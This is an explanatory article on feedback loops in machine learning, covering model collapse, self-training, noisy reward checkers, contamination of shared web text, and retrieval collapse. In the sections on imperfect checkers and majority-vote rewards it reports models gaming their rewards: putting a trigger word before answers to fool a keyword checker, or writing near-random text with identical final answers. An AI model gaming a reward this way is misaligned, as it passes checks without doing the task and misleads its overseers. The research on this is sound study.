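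The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the records from places with more patrols. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department drops 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With this filter, the forecasts of PredPol, a widely used policing program, fluctuated around the correct ratio in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without it, they varied wildly from run to run. The evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how often runaway feedback has occurred in real policing.

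### Generative models that read their own outputs

A generative model can produce its successor's training data directly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline in performance when developers repeatedly train such models on their own outputs. The paper attributes this decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

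In the extreme case, each model is trained only on its predecessor's outputs. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples shrinks to a single point. Its expected width halves about every 275 rounds with 100 samples per round, and about every 28,000 rounds with 10,000 samples. The variance shrinks towards zero in almost every run, even though its average over many runs stays the same. Similarly, a branching process with R = 1 dies out even though its expected count never changes.

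Image models can fail much sooner. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained successive image generators only on pictures from the previous generator, starting with sets of 1,024 to 32,768 real pictures. With the largest set, the models produced new images at first but could only copy their training data after several rounds, while with the smallest set the first model was already copying. The generated pictures bunched into tight clusters, but their overall spread stayed fairly stable, so someone who tracked only the variance could miss the decline.

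Developers will usually have some real data to mix in. Suppose a model estimates one number, such as the average length of customers' messages. Each round, a share s of the training messages comes from the current model and the rest are new real ones. The synthetic messages repeat the model's current error and the real ones don't, so

$$\text{next error} = s \times \text{old error} + \text{fresh sampling noise}$$

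If the fresh noise has variance σ², the variance of the error settles at σ²/(1 − s²). A systematic error with the same size and direction in every round builds up more, to 1/(1 − s) times its size in a single round.

| Synthetic share, s | Lasting variance, relative to the fresh noise | Lasting systematic error, relative to one round's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |

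The error increases with s, but there is no threshold below s = 1. The variance grows without limit only at s = 1, where it increases by σ² per round. Bounded and unbounded growth are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After 20 rounds, the variance is about 17σ² at s = 0.99 and 20σ² at s = 1.

A threshold below s = 1 appears when the learner amplifies errors. If the current model overestimates message length by 10 words and writes messages that are 12.5 words too long, its amplification g is 1.25. The condition for the loop to settle is then

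$$s \times g < 1$$

In this example, the synthetic share has to stay below 80%, or below 50% if g were 2. Lee and Zrnic's condition has the same form, with 1 − a in place of s and εβ/γ as an upper limit on g.

Bertrand and colleagues prove a condition for models with many parameters. Their developer keeps the same n real examples and adds λn fresh synthetic ones in each round, so s = λ/(1 + λ). Let d be the distance between the real data and the outputs of the best model that the architecture can represent. Let c be the least curvature of the likelihood around that model, and L the rate at which the curvature can change as the data shift. The best model is locally stable if

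$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{Ld}{c}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

The first model must also be close enough to the best one. A poor architecture (large d) or parameters that the data barely constrain (small c) reduce the amount of synthetic data that can be used.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the best model matches the real data exactly, d is zero, and the condition allows a synthetic share of up to one third. But real and synthetic examples then affect the parameters equally, so the gain near the best model is s, which is below one for any finite λ. In the paper's experiments, a generator of face images also stayed roughly as good as one retrained on real data alone when half of its training data were synthetic, which is above the limit. Bertrand and colleagues do show that some real data is necessary, since the bell curve collapses without any. With a limited number of examples,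 they guarantee only that the model probably stays near the best one, because sampling noise keeps moving it away.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the cases described so far, each round's synthetic data replace the previous round's. On the internet, old text mostly stays and new text joins it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the old data makes a large difference even when no new real data arrive.

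Take the message-length model again. It starts with one batch of real messages and writes another batch of the same size in every round. If it keeps all batches, its estimate in round i is the average of i of them. The newest batch is centred on the previous estimate, so adding it changes the average only through the batch's own sampling noise, divided by i. The variance that this noise adds is σ²/i², and the total is

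$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2$$

If each batch replaces the last, the noise isn't diluted, so every round adds a full σ². Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case where the developer discards all earlier data but generates i new batches in round i.

| Training data in round i | Variance after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
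|---|---|---|---|
| The newest batch only | 10σ² | 100σ² | Grows in proportion to the number of rounds |
| i new synthetic batches, nothing older | 2.9σ² | 5.2σ² | Grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1.55σ² | 1.63σ² | Levels off at 1.64σ² |

The middle row shows that larger training sets aren't enough to stop the growth. The old batches matter because they keep the estimate near the first one, which came from real data.

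Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for linear regression and test the idea on small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens (pieces of words), and generated a new set of the same size in each round. The error on held-out stories rose for every model when they replaced the earlier data with the new set, but stayed level or fell when they added the new set to the earlier data. With replacement, the error rose faster at a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely words more often. This could be amplification, though they didn't measure g.

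Results for other kinds of models were similar but less clear-cut. Models that generate molecular shapes, trained on 40,000 examples, kept a roughly constant error over eight rounds of accumulation. For a model that generates faces, trained on 200,000 photographs, the error still rose under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. The faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

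Keeping old data limits random error but only slows the growth of systematic error. If every synthetic batch is off by b in the same direction, the accumulated estimate moves by b/i in round i. The sum of these steps has no upper limit, and reaches 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after 100.

There is also disagreement about what a bounded error proves. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count error as collapse only if it grows without limit. A developer might instead ask whether the synthetic data made the model worse than real data would have. In the example, 100 batches of real messages would give a variance of 0.01σ², compared with 1.63σ² for one real batch and 99 synthetic ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

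Shi and colleagues summarise Dohmatob and colleagues' work on "strong model collapse" as finding that performance declines even when only a small fraction of the data is synthetic. The simple model shows how this can happen without any runaway. Suppose 1% of a training set comes from a generator with a fixed systematic error b. Sampling noise shrinks as the set grows, but an error of 0.01b remains at any size. Once the noise is smaller than that, more data of the same mixture hardly helps. A loop can therefore be well below its threshold and still lose most of the benefit of additional data.

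### What a steady supply of real data guarantees

In practice, people also keep writing. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a training set that gains both real and synthetic data in every round and never loses any. They prove that the model converges to the true distribution for any constant real share a above zero. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most of order

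$$t^{-\min(p,\,a)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when p = a. Here p is the learner's own rate, meaning that its error falls as $n^{-p}$ when it trains on n clean examples.

The averaging example explains why the real share appears as an exponent. In round t, the new batch makes up 1/t of all the data, and a share a of that batch is real data that moves the average towards the true value. The old error therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − a/t, and over many rounds these factors multiply to roughly $t^{-a}$. With a real share of 50%, the total number of rounds must grow fourfold to halve the error. With 10%, it must grow about 1,000-fold. The loop has no threshold, but at low real shares it would recover too slowly to matter for most purposes.

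The theorem assumes that the learner can reproduce any mixture in the relevant class as accurately as desired if it has enough data. This rules out a learner that keeps exaggerating no matter how much data it gets, which is the case in which s × g could exceed one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't directly cover training by likelihood or cross-entropy, the usual objectives for language models. If the real data have a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution.

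Their simulations ran for 2,000 rounds with 50 real examples per round and 50 repetitions, and the measured rates broadly matched the theory. For text, they fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round. With no real data, the variety of its outputs fell almost to zero. With 10% real data, its outputs stayed varied, and the model kept getting better at predicting held-out text. But it received new real text in every round, so part of the improvement may come from more training on real data. A test on images of handwritten digits, with 300 images per round for 300 rounds, also showed improvement at low shares of real data.

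Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, consider a developer who mixes the same original real data into every round. They introduce *recursive stability*, which limits how much the outputs after i generations can change if someone replaces one example in the original real set. Their bound on the final error has several terms, including one for drift across generations, which contains the factor

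$$\frac{1-(1-a)^i}{a} = 1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{i-1}, \qquad s = 1-a$$

This sum also produces the last column of the first table for generative models. At a real share of 10%, the factor is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. As the real share approaches zero, the factor approaches i, the number of generations, so the drift grows in proportion to i.

Keeping the share of real data constant limits only this drift. The bound also requires the model's sensitivity to single examples to shrink fast enough as the dataset grows. Fu and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, meet this requirement in a restricted setting called in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its input. They also find that adding synthetic data reduces the error from having too few examples but increases the drift, and that the best amount of synthetic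 data is larger when real data are scarce. Because these are upper bounds, a loop that doesn't meet their conditions may still behave well.

### Models that train on each other

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) represent this as a network. Each model i trains on its own real data plus synthetic data, a fraction $w_{ij}$ of which comes from model j.

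The amplification factor $\beta_i$ is an upper limit on how strongly retraining model i passes on a small error in its synthetic data. It rises with the synthetic share and with the model's sensitivity to the models it learns from. Multiplying each $\beta_i$ by the fractions $w_{ij}$ gives a matrix that works much like the next-generation matrix for diseases with several kinds of host. If the matrix's spectral radius is below one, a steady state of the network is locally stable. For a single model whose steady state matches its real data exactly, the condition reduces to s × g < 1.

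If two models have factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the first exceeds the limit on its own and has no guarantee of stability. If each takes its synthetic data only from the other, the spectral radius is √(1.5 × 0.5) = 0.87, and the pair is stable. If each takes half from itself and half from the other, the radius is exactly 1. So exchanging data can spread an error to other models, but it can also stabilise a model that would otherwise be at risk. The connections affect the spectral radius only when the factors differ. If all models have the same factor β, the radius is β for every network, because each model's fractions add up to one.

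The theorem assumes that a steady state exists and describes only small disturbances around it. To test its predictions in practice, Wei and colleagues connected four image generators in several networks. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and trained on 10,000 images, some real and some synthetic. Image quality fell as the synthetic share rose, and it fell differently in networks with the same overall connection strength. Shorter cycles between models reduced the damage for these images but sometimes increased it in tests on artificial data. The image results carry some uncertainty because training was resource-intensive, so the team varied the random seed between rounds instead of repeating whole runs.

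A stable network can still lose variety. Suppose four models have different real data, and half of each model's training set is synthetic, drawn equally from the outputs of all four. If each model reproduces its training mixture exactly, the differences between the models' average outputs are half those between the averages of their real data, and the variance across models is a quarter as large. In the experiments, denser networks and larger synthetic shares generally made the models more alike. Models that trained only on their own outputs were an exception, but Wei and colleagues attribute their remaining differences to instability.

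## Models that label their own training data

In self-training, also called pseudo-labelling, a developer with many examples but few labels trains a model on the labelled examples and uses it to label the rest. The developer keeps the labels in which the model is most confident and trains the next model on them. If one of those labels is wrong, the next model can learn to repeat the mistake.

### The cut-off and the critical value

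Suppose the operator of a spam filter adds to its training data every label that the filter gives with at least 90% confidence. The operator can change this cut-off but not the loop's critical value, which is a gain of one. Above that value, wrong labels multiply whatever the cut-off.

The cut-off affects the loop's gain. Let φ be the share of correct labels that clear it and ψ the share of wrong ones. If the retrained filter is wrong about as often as its training labels were, each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct labels by ψ/φ, which is the gain. For example, if 60% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones clear the cut-off, the gain is one third. A filter that starts out wrong on 20% of messages is wrong on 7.7% after one round and 2.7% after two.

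A stricter cut-off doesn't always lower the gain. If only 20% of right labels clear a 99% cut-off, but 10% of wrong ones still do, the gain rises to one half. This happens when some of the filter's mistakes have very high confidence.

A model's confidence in an answer can be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

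The gain can also change during training. A model that has trained on a wrong label is usually more confident in it the next time, which raises ψ. A loop that starts below the critical value may therefore rise above it.

### When neighbouring examples correct wrong labels

A retrained model can also be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that it must be under a certain condition. They train the model to fit the pseudo-labels but penalise it for changing its answer when an example changes slightly. Two photographs are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or blurring, could make them the same.

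The main assumption, called *expansion*, is that any small group of examples from a class has a much larger group of neighbours in that class. If the first model labelled a few photographs of dogs as cats, those photographs have many neighbours that it labelled correctly. A model that must give neighbours the same label therefore does better by labelling them all as dogs.

In symbols, let $P_i(V)$ be the share of class i that lies in a group V, and let N(V) be the group together with its neighbours. Expansion by a factor c means that for every sufficiently small V,

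$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\ 1\}$$

The theorem requires a starting accuracy above two thirds in every class, and expansion by a factor above 3 for all groups up to the size of the worst class's error rate. Take c as the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by that error rate. Then

$$\text{new error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{old error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where μ is the share of examples that a small change could carry into another class. The first factor comes from counting neighbours. A group of mistakes has at least c − 1 times as many correctly labelled neighbours, so the new model can keep at most about 1/(c − 1) of the old mistakes, and it can add at most as many new ones.

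The gain is at most 2/(c − 1), which is below one when c exceeds 3. The starting accuracy limits how large c can be. If 30% of the labels in the worst class are wrong, c can't exceed 3.33, so the limit on the gain is at least 0.86. If 10% are wrong, the limit can be as low as 0.22. When classes overlap slightly, some error remains. With c = 5 and μ = 0.1%, repeated rounds would bring the bound on the error down to 0.5%, provided the conditions held each time.

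This guarantee covers one round of training and assumes that training finds the best possible model. If the factor is above one, the number of wrong labels may still fall, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem includes no confidence cut-off, so an operator can't use it to choose one. Expansion is hard to check because it concerns all possible examples, not just the training set. Wei and colleagues looked for it in pictures from an image generator, which can supply as many neighbours as needed.

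### What a selector has to achieve

Developers can also use a separate selector, such as a program or a second model, to decide which labels to admit. Feng and colleagues derive how good it has to be when there are two classes and unlimited synthetic data. If the generator labels a share p of examples wrongly, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the true labels if p is above $p_*$. The condition amounts to wrong labels being a minority of those admitted. Without selection, ψ equals φ and the limit is 50%. A selector that admits 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

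The gain for this selector is one third, well below the critical value, yet the loop can still fail. Suppose 80% of the generator's labels are wrong and selection reduces that to 57%. A model that copied this mixture would be wrong 57% of the time, and further rounds would reduce the error to 31% and then 13%. But the model in the theorem averages over so many examples that it learns the majority label everywhere, so it is wrong about everything. Here $p_*$ is a boundary share, like the 50% boundary for majority copying, and a low gain prevents failure only when the share of wrong labels is below $p_*$.

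The eigenvalue experiment tested a less extreme version, with a generator trained on 200,000 correct examples. A new model trained on 10 million unselected synthetic examples did worse than the generator, while perfect selection nearly doubled the accuracy. With selectors that let some wrong answers through, the new model overtook the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. But they also report that the generator's single answers were within the same 1% tolerance for only 20.2% of matrices, an error rate of about 80%. The experiment therefore supports the value of selection more strongly than the exact threshold.

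A more capable model doesn't necessarily select better training data. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model summarised news articles, and the team kept the 12.5%, 25% or 50% of summaries that a selector model rated most likely. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself selected produced a better model than the original. Selection by a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random choice. The team attributes the difference to Llama-2 favouring summaries that were easy to learn from. The new model was also trained on articles that the original hadn't been trained on, so the improvement didn't come from the selector alone.

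### Rewards from an imperfect checker

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Checkers make mistakes. A program that tests code may accept a faulty solution, and one that checks arithmetic may reject 0.5 because the reference answer is written as 1/2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for such training. In the notation used here, φ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts (the true-positive rate) and ψ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Their difference is Youden's index, J = φ − ψ. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers to a task changes as

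$$p' = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, right answers earn more than the average attempt at the same task and wrong ones die out. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. At J = 0, the checker rewards both equally and there is no systematic change. This is also the point at which ψ/φ equals one. Unlike $p_*$, the threshold doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong at the start, because training compares attempts at the same task with each other and doesn't imitate the majority. The model does need to get the task right occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce.

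To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate tasks at the first attempt. The results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
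|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction occurs where the theory predicts, although only one setting tested a J below zero. The collapse at that setting was surprisingly fast for a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write overlong answers, which the software scored as wrong, lowering J further. Their claim that, when J is positive, noise merely slows learning goes beyond the data, since the noisier runs had not caught up when training ended. In theory, a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the sharp transition smooth.

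Other experiments with random errors mostly fit the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without flips. With half of them flipped (J = 0), it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning.

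Developers may care more about how much noise does little harm than about the point at which learning reverses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that Qwen3 8B stayed within one percentage point of noise-free training at noise rates of up to 20%. They caution that this doesn't establish a general tolerance threshold.

The rule fails when a model can learn to trigger the checker's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly correct reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker, according to Gupta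 and Joshi.

An operator who measured J only before training would not foresee this. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first and the checker is otherwise perfect, J starts at 0.99, which would suggest almost ideal learning. But the checker always rewards answers with the word, so they become more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts everything and J is zero.

Some repeatable errors don't spread like this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small programming model for 400 steps with a widely used set of tests. The set has about three tests per task and accepts some faulty programs. A second version trained with about a hundred different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on separate tasks the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart. The share of rewarded faulty programs didn't grow during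 training. Two other models gave similar results, with the share flat in one and declining in the other. All three had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit errors in the tests.

### Majority votes as rewards

The checkers described so far stayed the same while the model changed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with the model's own votes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and received a reward for each solution that reached the most common final answer. The model was never shown the correct answers.

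At first, this worked well. The team trained on three sets of problems: 12,000 from a collection called MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 harder ones from a set called DAPO. On separate competition problems, peak accuracy was about twice the original model's in all three cases. For MATH and AIME, it matched the accuracy from training with correct answers.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. On MATH, accuracy collapsed similarly after more than two passes through the data. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees that its answers agree.

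Voting checks answers perfectly (J = 1) on problems where the right answer is already the most common, but J is negative on all the others. By itself, this would only make the model settle on its most common answer to each problem, and accuracy would level off. The collapse came from a shortcut that works across all problems.

A control experiment suggests that the feedback was the cause. The team had the original model label every problem by vote before training, then kept those labels fixed. These labels also contained errors, but training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that gives the same answer to everything no longer earns the full reward, because its answers can't change the labels.

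This evidence shows a late failure but doesn't locate a threshold. To find one, the team would have had to vary something gradually, such as how often the labels are updated, and look for the point at which the outcome changes. The delay doesn't show whether the shortcut was growing from the start, unnoticed while it was rare, or whether its gain rose above 1 only later in training. Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and allowed improvement over three passes, so problem difficulty matters, but the experiment doesn't show at what difficulty the outcome changes.

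### A judge trained on its own verdicts

A model that judges other models' answers can also learn from its own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a judge that had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether an answer met those wishes. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged stayed the same and each critique looked plausible on its own.

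Li and colleagues explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a model retrained only on its own output can't gain information about the task. If X is the task and $Z_t$ the model after t rounds, their mutual information (how much knowing one reveals about the other) can't increase:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

The early gains from majority voting are consistent with this, because the original model's most common answers were already better than its typical ones, and training taught it to give them more often. The inequality doesn't determine whether a judge will become stricter or more lenient, or stay the same.

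Even at a gain of exactly one, a slight bias towards rejection would make the judge stricter by the same amount every round and eventually lead to the same result, so the judge's decline doesn't show that its gain was above one. The size of the drop in acceptance rate from round to round would help to tell these cases apart, but the account comes from ongoing work and gives no acceptance rates.

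## Web text shared by many models

Language models trained on web text learn from each other's outputs as well as their own. A developer who trains a model on web pages includes text that people produced with other companies' models, and the new model's output may later enter those companies' training data. No single operator controls this shared text or can clean it alone. Wang's two-layer model of text collections and AI models gives a reproduction number for this exchange.

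### Six rates and one number

The model has six rates, all per month:

| Rate | What it measures | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_D$ | Contamination of clean text collections by contaminated models | 0.216 |
| $\gamma_D$ | Detection and removal of contaminated text | 0.099 |
| $\mu_D$ | Old collections dropping out of use | 0.020 |
| $\beta_M$ | Contamination of clean models by contaminated collections | 0.340 |
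| $\gamma_M$ | Retraining of contaminated models on clean data | 0.060 |
| $\mu_M$ | Retirement of old models | 0.030 |

If every model were contaminated, clean collections would become contaminated at the full rate $\beta_D$. If only a tenth of the models are, the rate is a tenth of that. The same holds for $\beta_M$ in the other direction. With S for clean, I for contaminated and N for the total number of each kind, the contaminated groups change as

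$$I_D' = \beta_D\frac{I_M}{N_M}S_D - (\gamma_D+\mu_D)I_D, \qquad I_M' = \beta_M\frac{I_D}{N_D}S_M - (\gamma_M+\mu_M)I_M$$

In the baseline, five new collections and three new models appear each month, so the totals level off at 5/0.02 = 250 collections and 3/0.03 = 100 models.

To derive R, put one contaminated model into this system while everything else is clean. It stays contaminated for 1/(0.060 + 0.030) = 11.1 months on average. In each of those months it contaminates 0.216 × 250/100 = 0.54 collections, which makes 6.0 in total. Each contaminated collection lasts 1/(0.099 + 0.020) = 8.4 months and contaminates 0.340 × 100/250 = 0.136 models a month, or 1.14 in total. One contaminated model therefore leads to 6.0 × 1.14 = 6.9 others. The population sizes cancel in this product, which leaves

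$$R^2 = \frac{\beta_D\,\beta_M}{(\gamma_D+\mu_D)(\gamma_M+\mu_M)} = 6.86, \qquad R = 2.62$$

R counts single transmissions, so a comparison between the web and a loop with only one kind of item should use the full-cycle figure of 6.9.

Wang also gives an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, with the same $\mu_D$ and $\mu_M$:

| Scenario | $\beta_D$ | $\gamma_D$ | $\beta_M$ | $\gamma_M$ | R | Growth over a full cycle (R²) |
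|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Baseline | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 2.62 | 6.9 |
| Pessimistic | 0.231 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 6.63 | 44 |

### What the calibration counts as transmission

All three scenarios are above the threshold, but this depends heavily on how Wang arrives at the rates. The value of $\beta_D$ comes from six estimates of the AI-written share of web text. They rise from about 5% in January 2023 to 55% in January 2025, and the last one, 74% in April 2025, is a projection. An exponential curve through these points grows at a rate g of about 0.098 a month, which means that the share doubles every seven months. Because this growth is what remains after removal, Wang adds the removal rates back:

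$$\beta_D = g + \gamma_D + \mu_D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\beta_D}{\gamma_D+\mu_D} = 1 + \frac{g}{\gamma_D+\mu_D}$$

The text side of R² is therefore above one whenever AI text is growing, whatever the reason for the growth.

The most obvious reason for the rise in the AI-written share of web text is that more people use chatbots to write. If every developer trained only on text from before 2020, there would be no loop, because no model could learn from newer web pages. The AI-written share would still rise as more people adopted chatbots, and the calibration would give the same $\beta_D$. Text from a model that never trained on AI text is a seed, but this method counts it as a copy. Much of the rise in 2023 probably came from such text, since that year's chatbots had learned mostly from human writing.

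In principle $\beta_M$ could correct for this, because it would be zero if no developer trained on new web text. But Wang calculates it from how often developers retrain their models and how much of the training data comes from the web. This measures exposure, not the copy probability, so R contains no measured value for the most important step. The removal rate $\gamma_D$ is also rough, because Wang multiplies the share of AI text that detectors catch (about 85%) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12%) and treats the product as a monthly rate.

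The arithmetic is also flawed because the formula for $\beta_D$ holds for a single population, while growth in the two-layer model depends on all six rates. With the baseline rates, contamination in the two-layer equations at first doubles every 4.2 months, much faster than in the data used for calibration. Lowering $\beta_D$ to 0.12 would match the observed growth and reduce R to about 1.95. The scenarios also change $\gamma_D$ without recalculating $\beta_D$ from it. Recalculating it would by itself narrow the range from 1.10 to 6.63 down to roughly 1.4 to 5.1.

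None of these corrections brings R below one, but they don't address the seeds or the missing copy probability. Wang's uncertainty analysis doesn't address them either. R exceeded one in 98.2% of the 7,168 combinations of rates in that analysis, but the combinations came from ranges that Wang chose, and the midpoints of those ranges already give an R of 2.67.

Wang calls the values illustrative and says that nobody has measured the R of the AI ecosystem. The formula shows how the guesses combine, and one plausible set of them gives an R above one, but the scenarios can't establish which side of the threshold the web is on.

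The equations also treat all models as equally influential. Wang tested this with a simulation that tracked 100 collections and 50 models individually. When most of them were connected and had equal traffic, the equations explained about 97% of the variation in the simulated contamination. When a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the rest, the equations explained only 29%. The second case seems more realistic, because a few popular chatbots probably write much of the AI text on the web.

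### Training GPT-2 on GPT-2's text

Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. In each of seven generations, the current model wrote a set of texts, which Wang mixed with fresh real ones. Wang then trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. Each training set held 2,000 texts in the experiments with encyclopedia articles and 1,500 in those with Shakespeare. Wang ran each setting three times, for a total of 192 training runs.

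The outcome was perplexity on 500 real texts that the models hadn't seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 33 is as bad as guessing among 33 equally likely tokens every time. On encyclopedia articles, the control chain, which trained only on real text, stayed at about 33.5. The other chains ended above it:

| Synthetic share | Extra perplexity after one generation | After seven generations |
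|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 15.5 | 93.5 |

Each increase in the share of synthetic text did more damage, and the increase from 75% to 100% did by far the most. The Shakespeare results showed the same pattern, with 4.0 extra points at 50% and 187 at 100%. At 100%, the encyclopedia models also became repetitive. The proportion of distinct word pairs in their texts fell from 0.68 to 0.38.

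In the mixed chains, at least 70% of the final damage was already present after one generation, so repetition added little. Some of that early damage may come from having less real text rather than from the synthetic text. A chain with a 50% synthetic share trained on 1,000 real texts per generation, while the control trained on 2,000. Adding a chain trained on only 1,000 real texts would have separated the two effects.

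Wang reads the results as consistent with growth above the threshold at 100% and close to it at lower shares, but doesn't claim to have located a threshold. The data don't clearly support this reading even at 100%. Above the threshold, a small error should grow by more in each generation than in the one before. At 100%, perplexity rose by about 16 points per generation between the first and third generations, but by only about 10 per generation between the fifth and seventh. This looks more like errors accumulating at a gain of one or less, although a constant gain may not apply to errors this large.

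A statistical comparison favoured continued growth over a plateau at every synthetic share above zero, but with so few generations, slow growth is hard to distinguish from a slow approach to a limit. The simple averaging model for a single line of models, which has no threshold below a synthetic share of 100%, would also produce mild damage at 75% and runaway damage at 100%. Running chains at 90%, 95% and 99% for much longer would be a better test.

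These experiments followed single lines of models, so they didn't test the effect of several models sharing web text. To test that, Wang ran another 1,088 training runs in which one, three or five models wrote the synthetic texts. The pool stayed at 2,000 texts, and every model trained on all of it. With fully synthetic data, one model ended 87.6 points above the control, and groups of three and five both ended 85.6 points above. The difference between one model and five has borderline statistical significance (p = 0.047 in a one-sided test and 0.068 in a two-sided one). With half real data, the difference disappeared (2.20 points for one model and 2.18 for five).

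So the share of synthetic text mattered far more than the number of sources. But the sources were all copies of GPT-2 trained on the same pool and differed only in their random seeds. Models from different companies differ much more, and this experiment can't show whether their errors would partly cancel out or reinforce each other.

### When a model finds its own articles

A training loop takes months, because an error on a web page doesn't reach a model until the next one is trained. A loop through search is much faster, because many assistants now look up web pages while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and can read an article soon after publication.

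In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a model keeps finding articles based on its own answers. They started with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in response to them in January 2026. Most questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best Twitch streamers, and the rest were open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding. In every round, the model answered a question ten times from the same references. They then told the model to expand one or more of the answers into online articles without changing their content. These *self-authored* articles became references for the next round.

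There were three versions of the simulation. The table gives the share of questions that ended in collapse with GPT-5.2 Chat, an OpenAI model:

| Version | What changes between rounds | Comparisons | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, 10 rounds | New articles replace every reference | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One, 20 rounds | One new article replaces one reference | 88% | 95% |
| Search, 30 rounds | One new article joins a pool, and a search picks ten passages from it | 77% | 75% |

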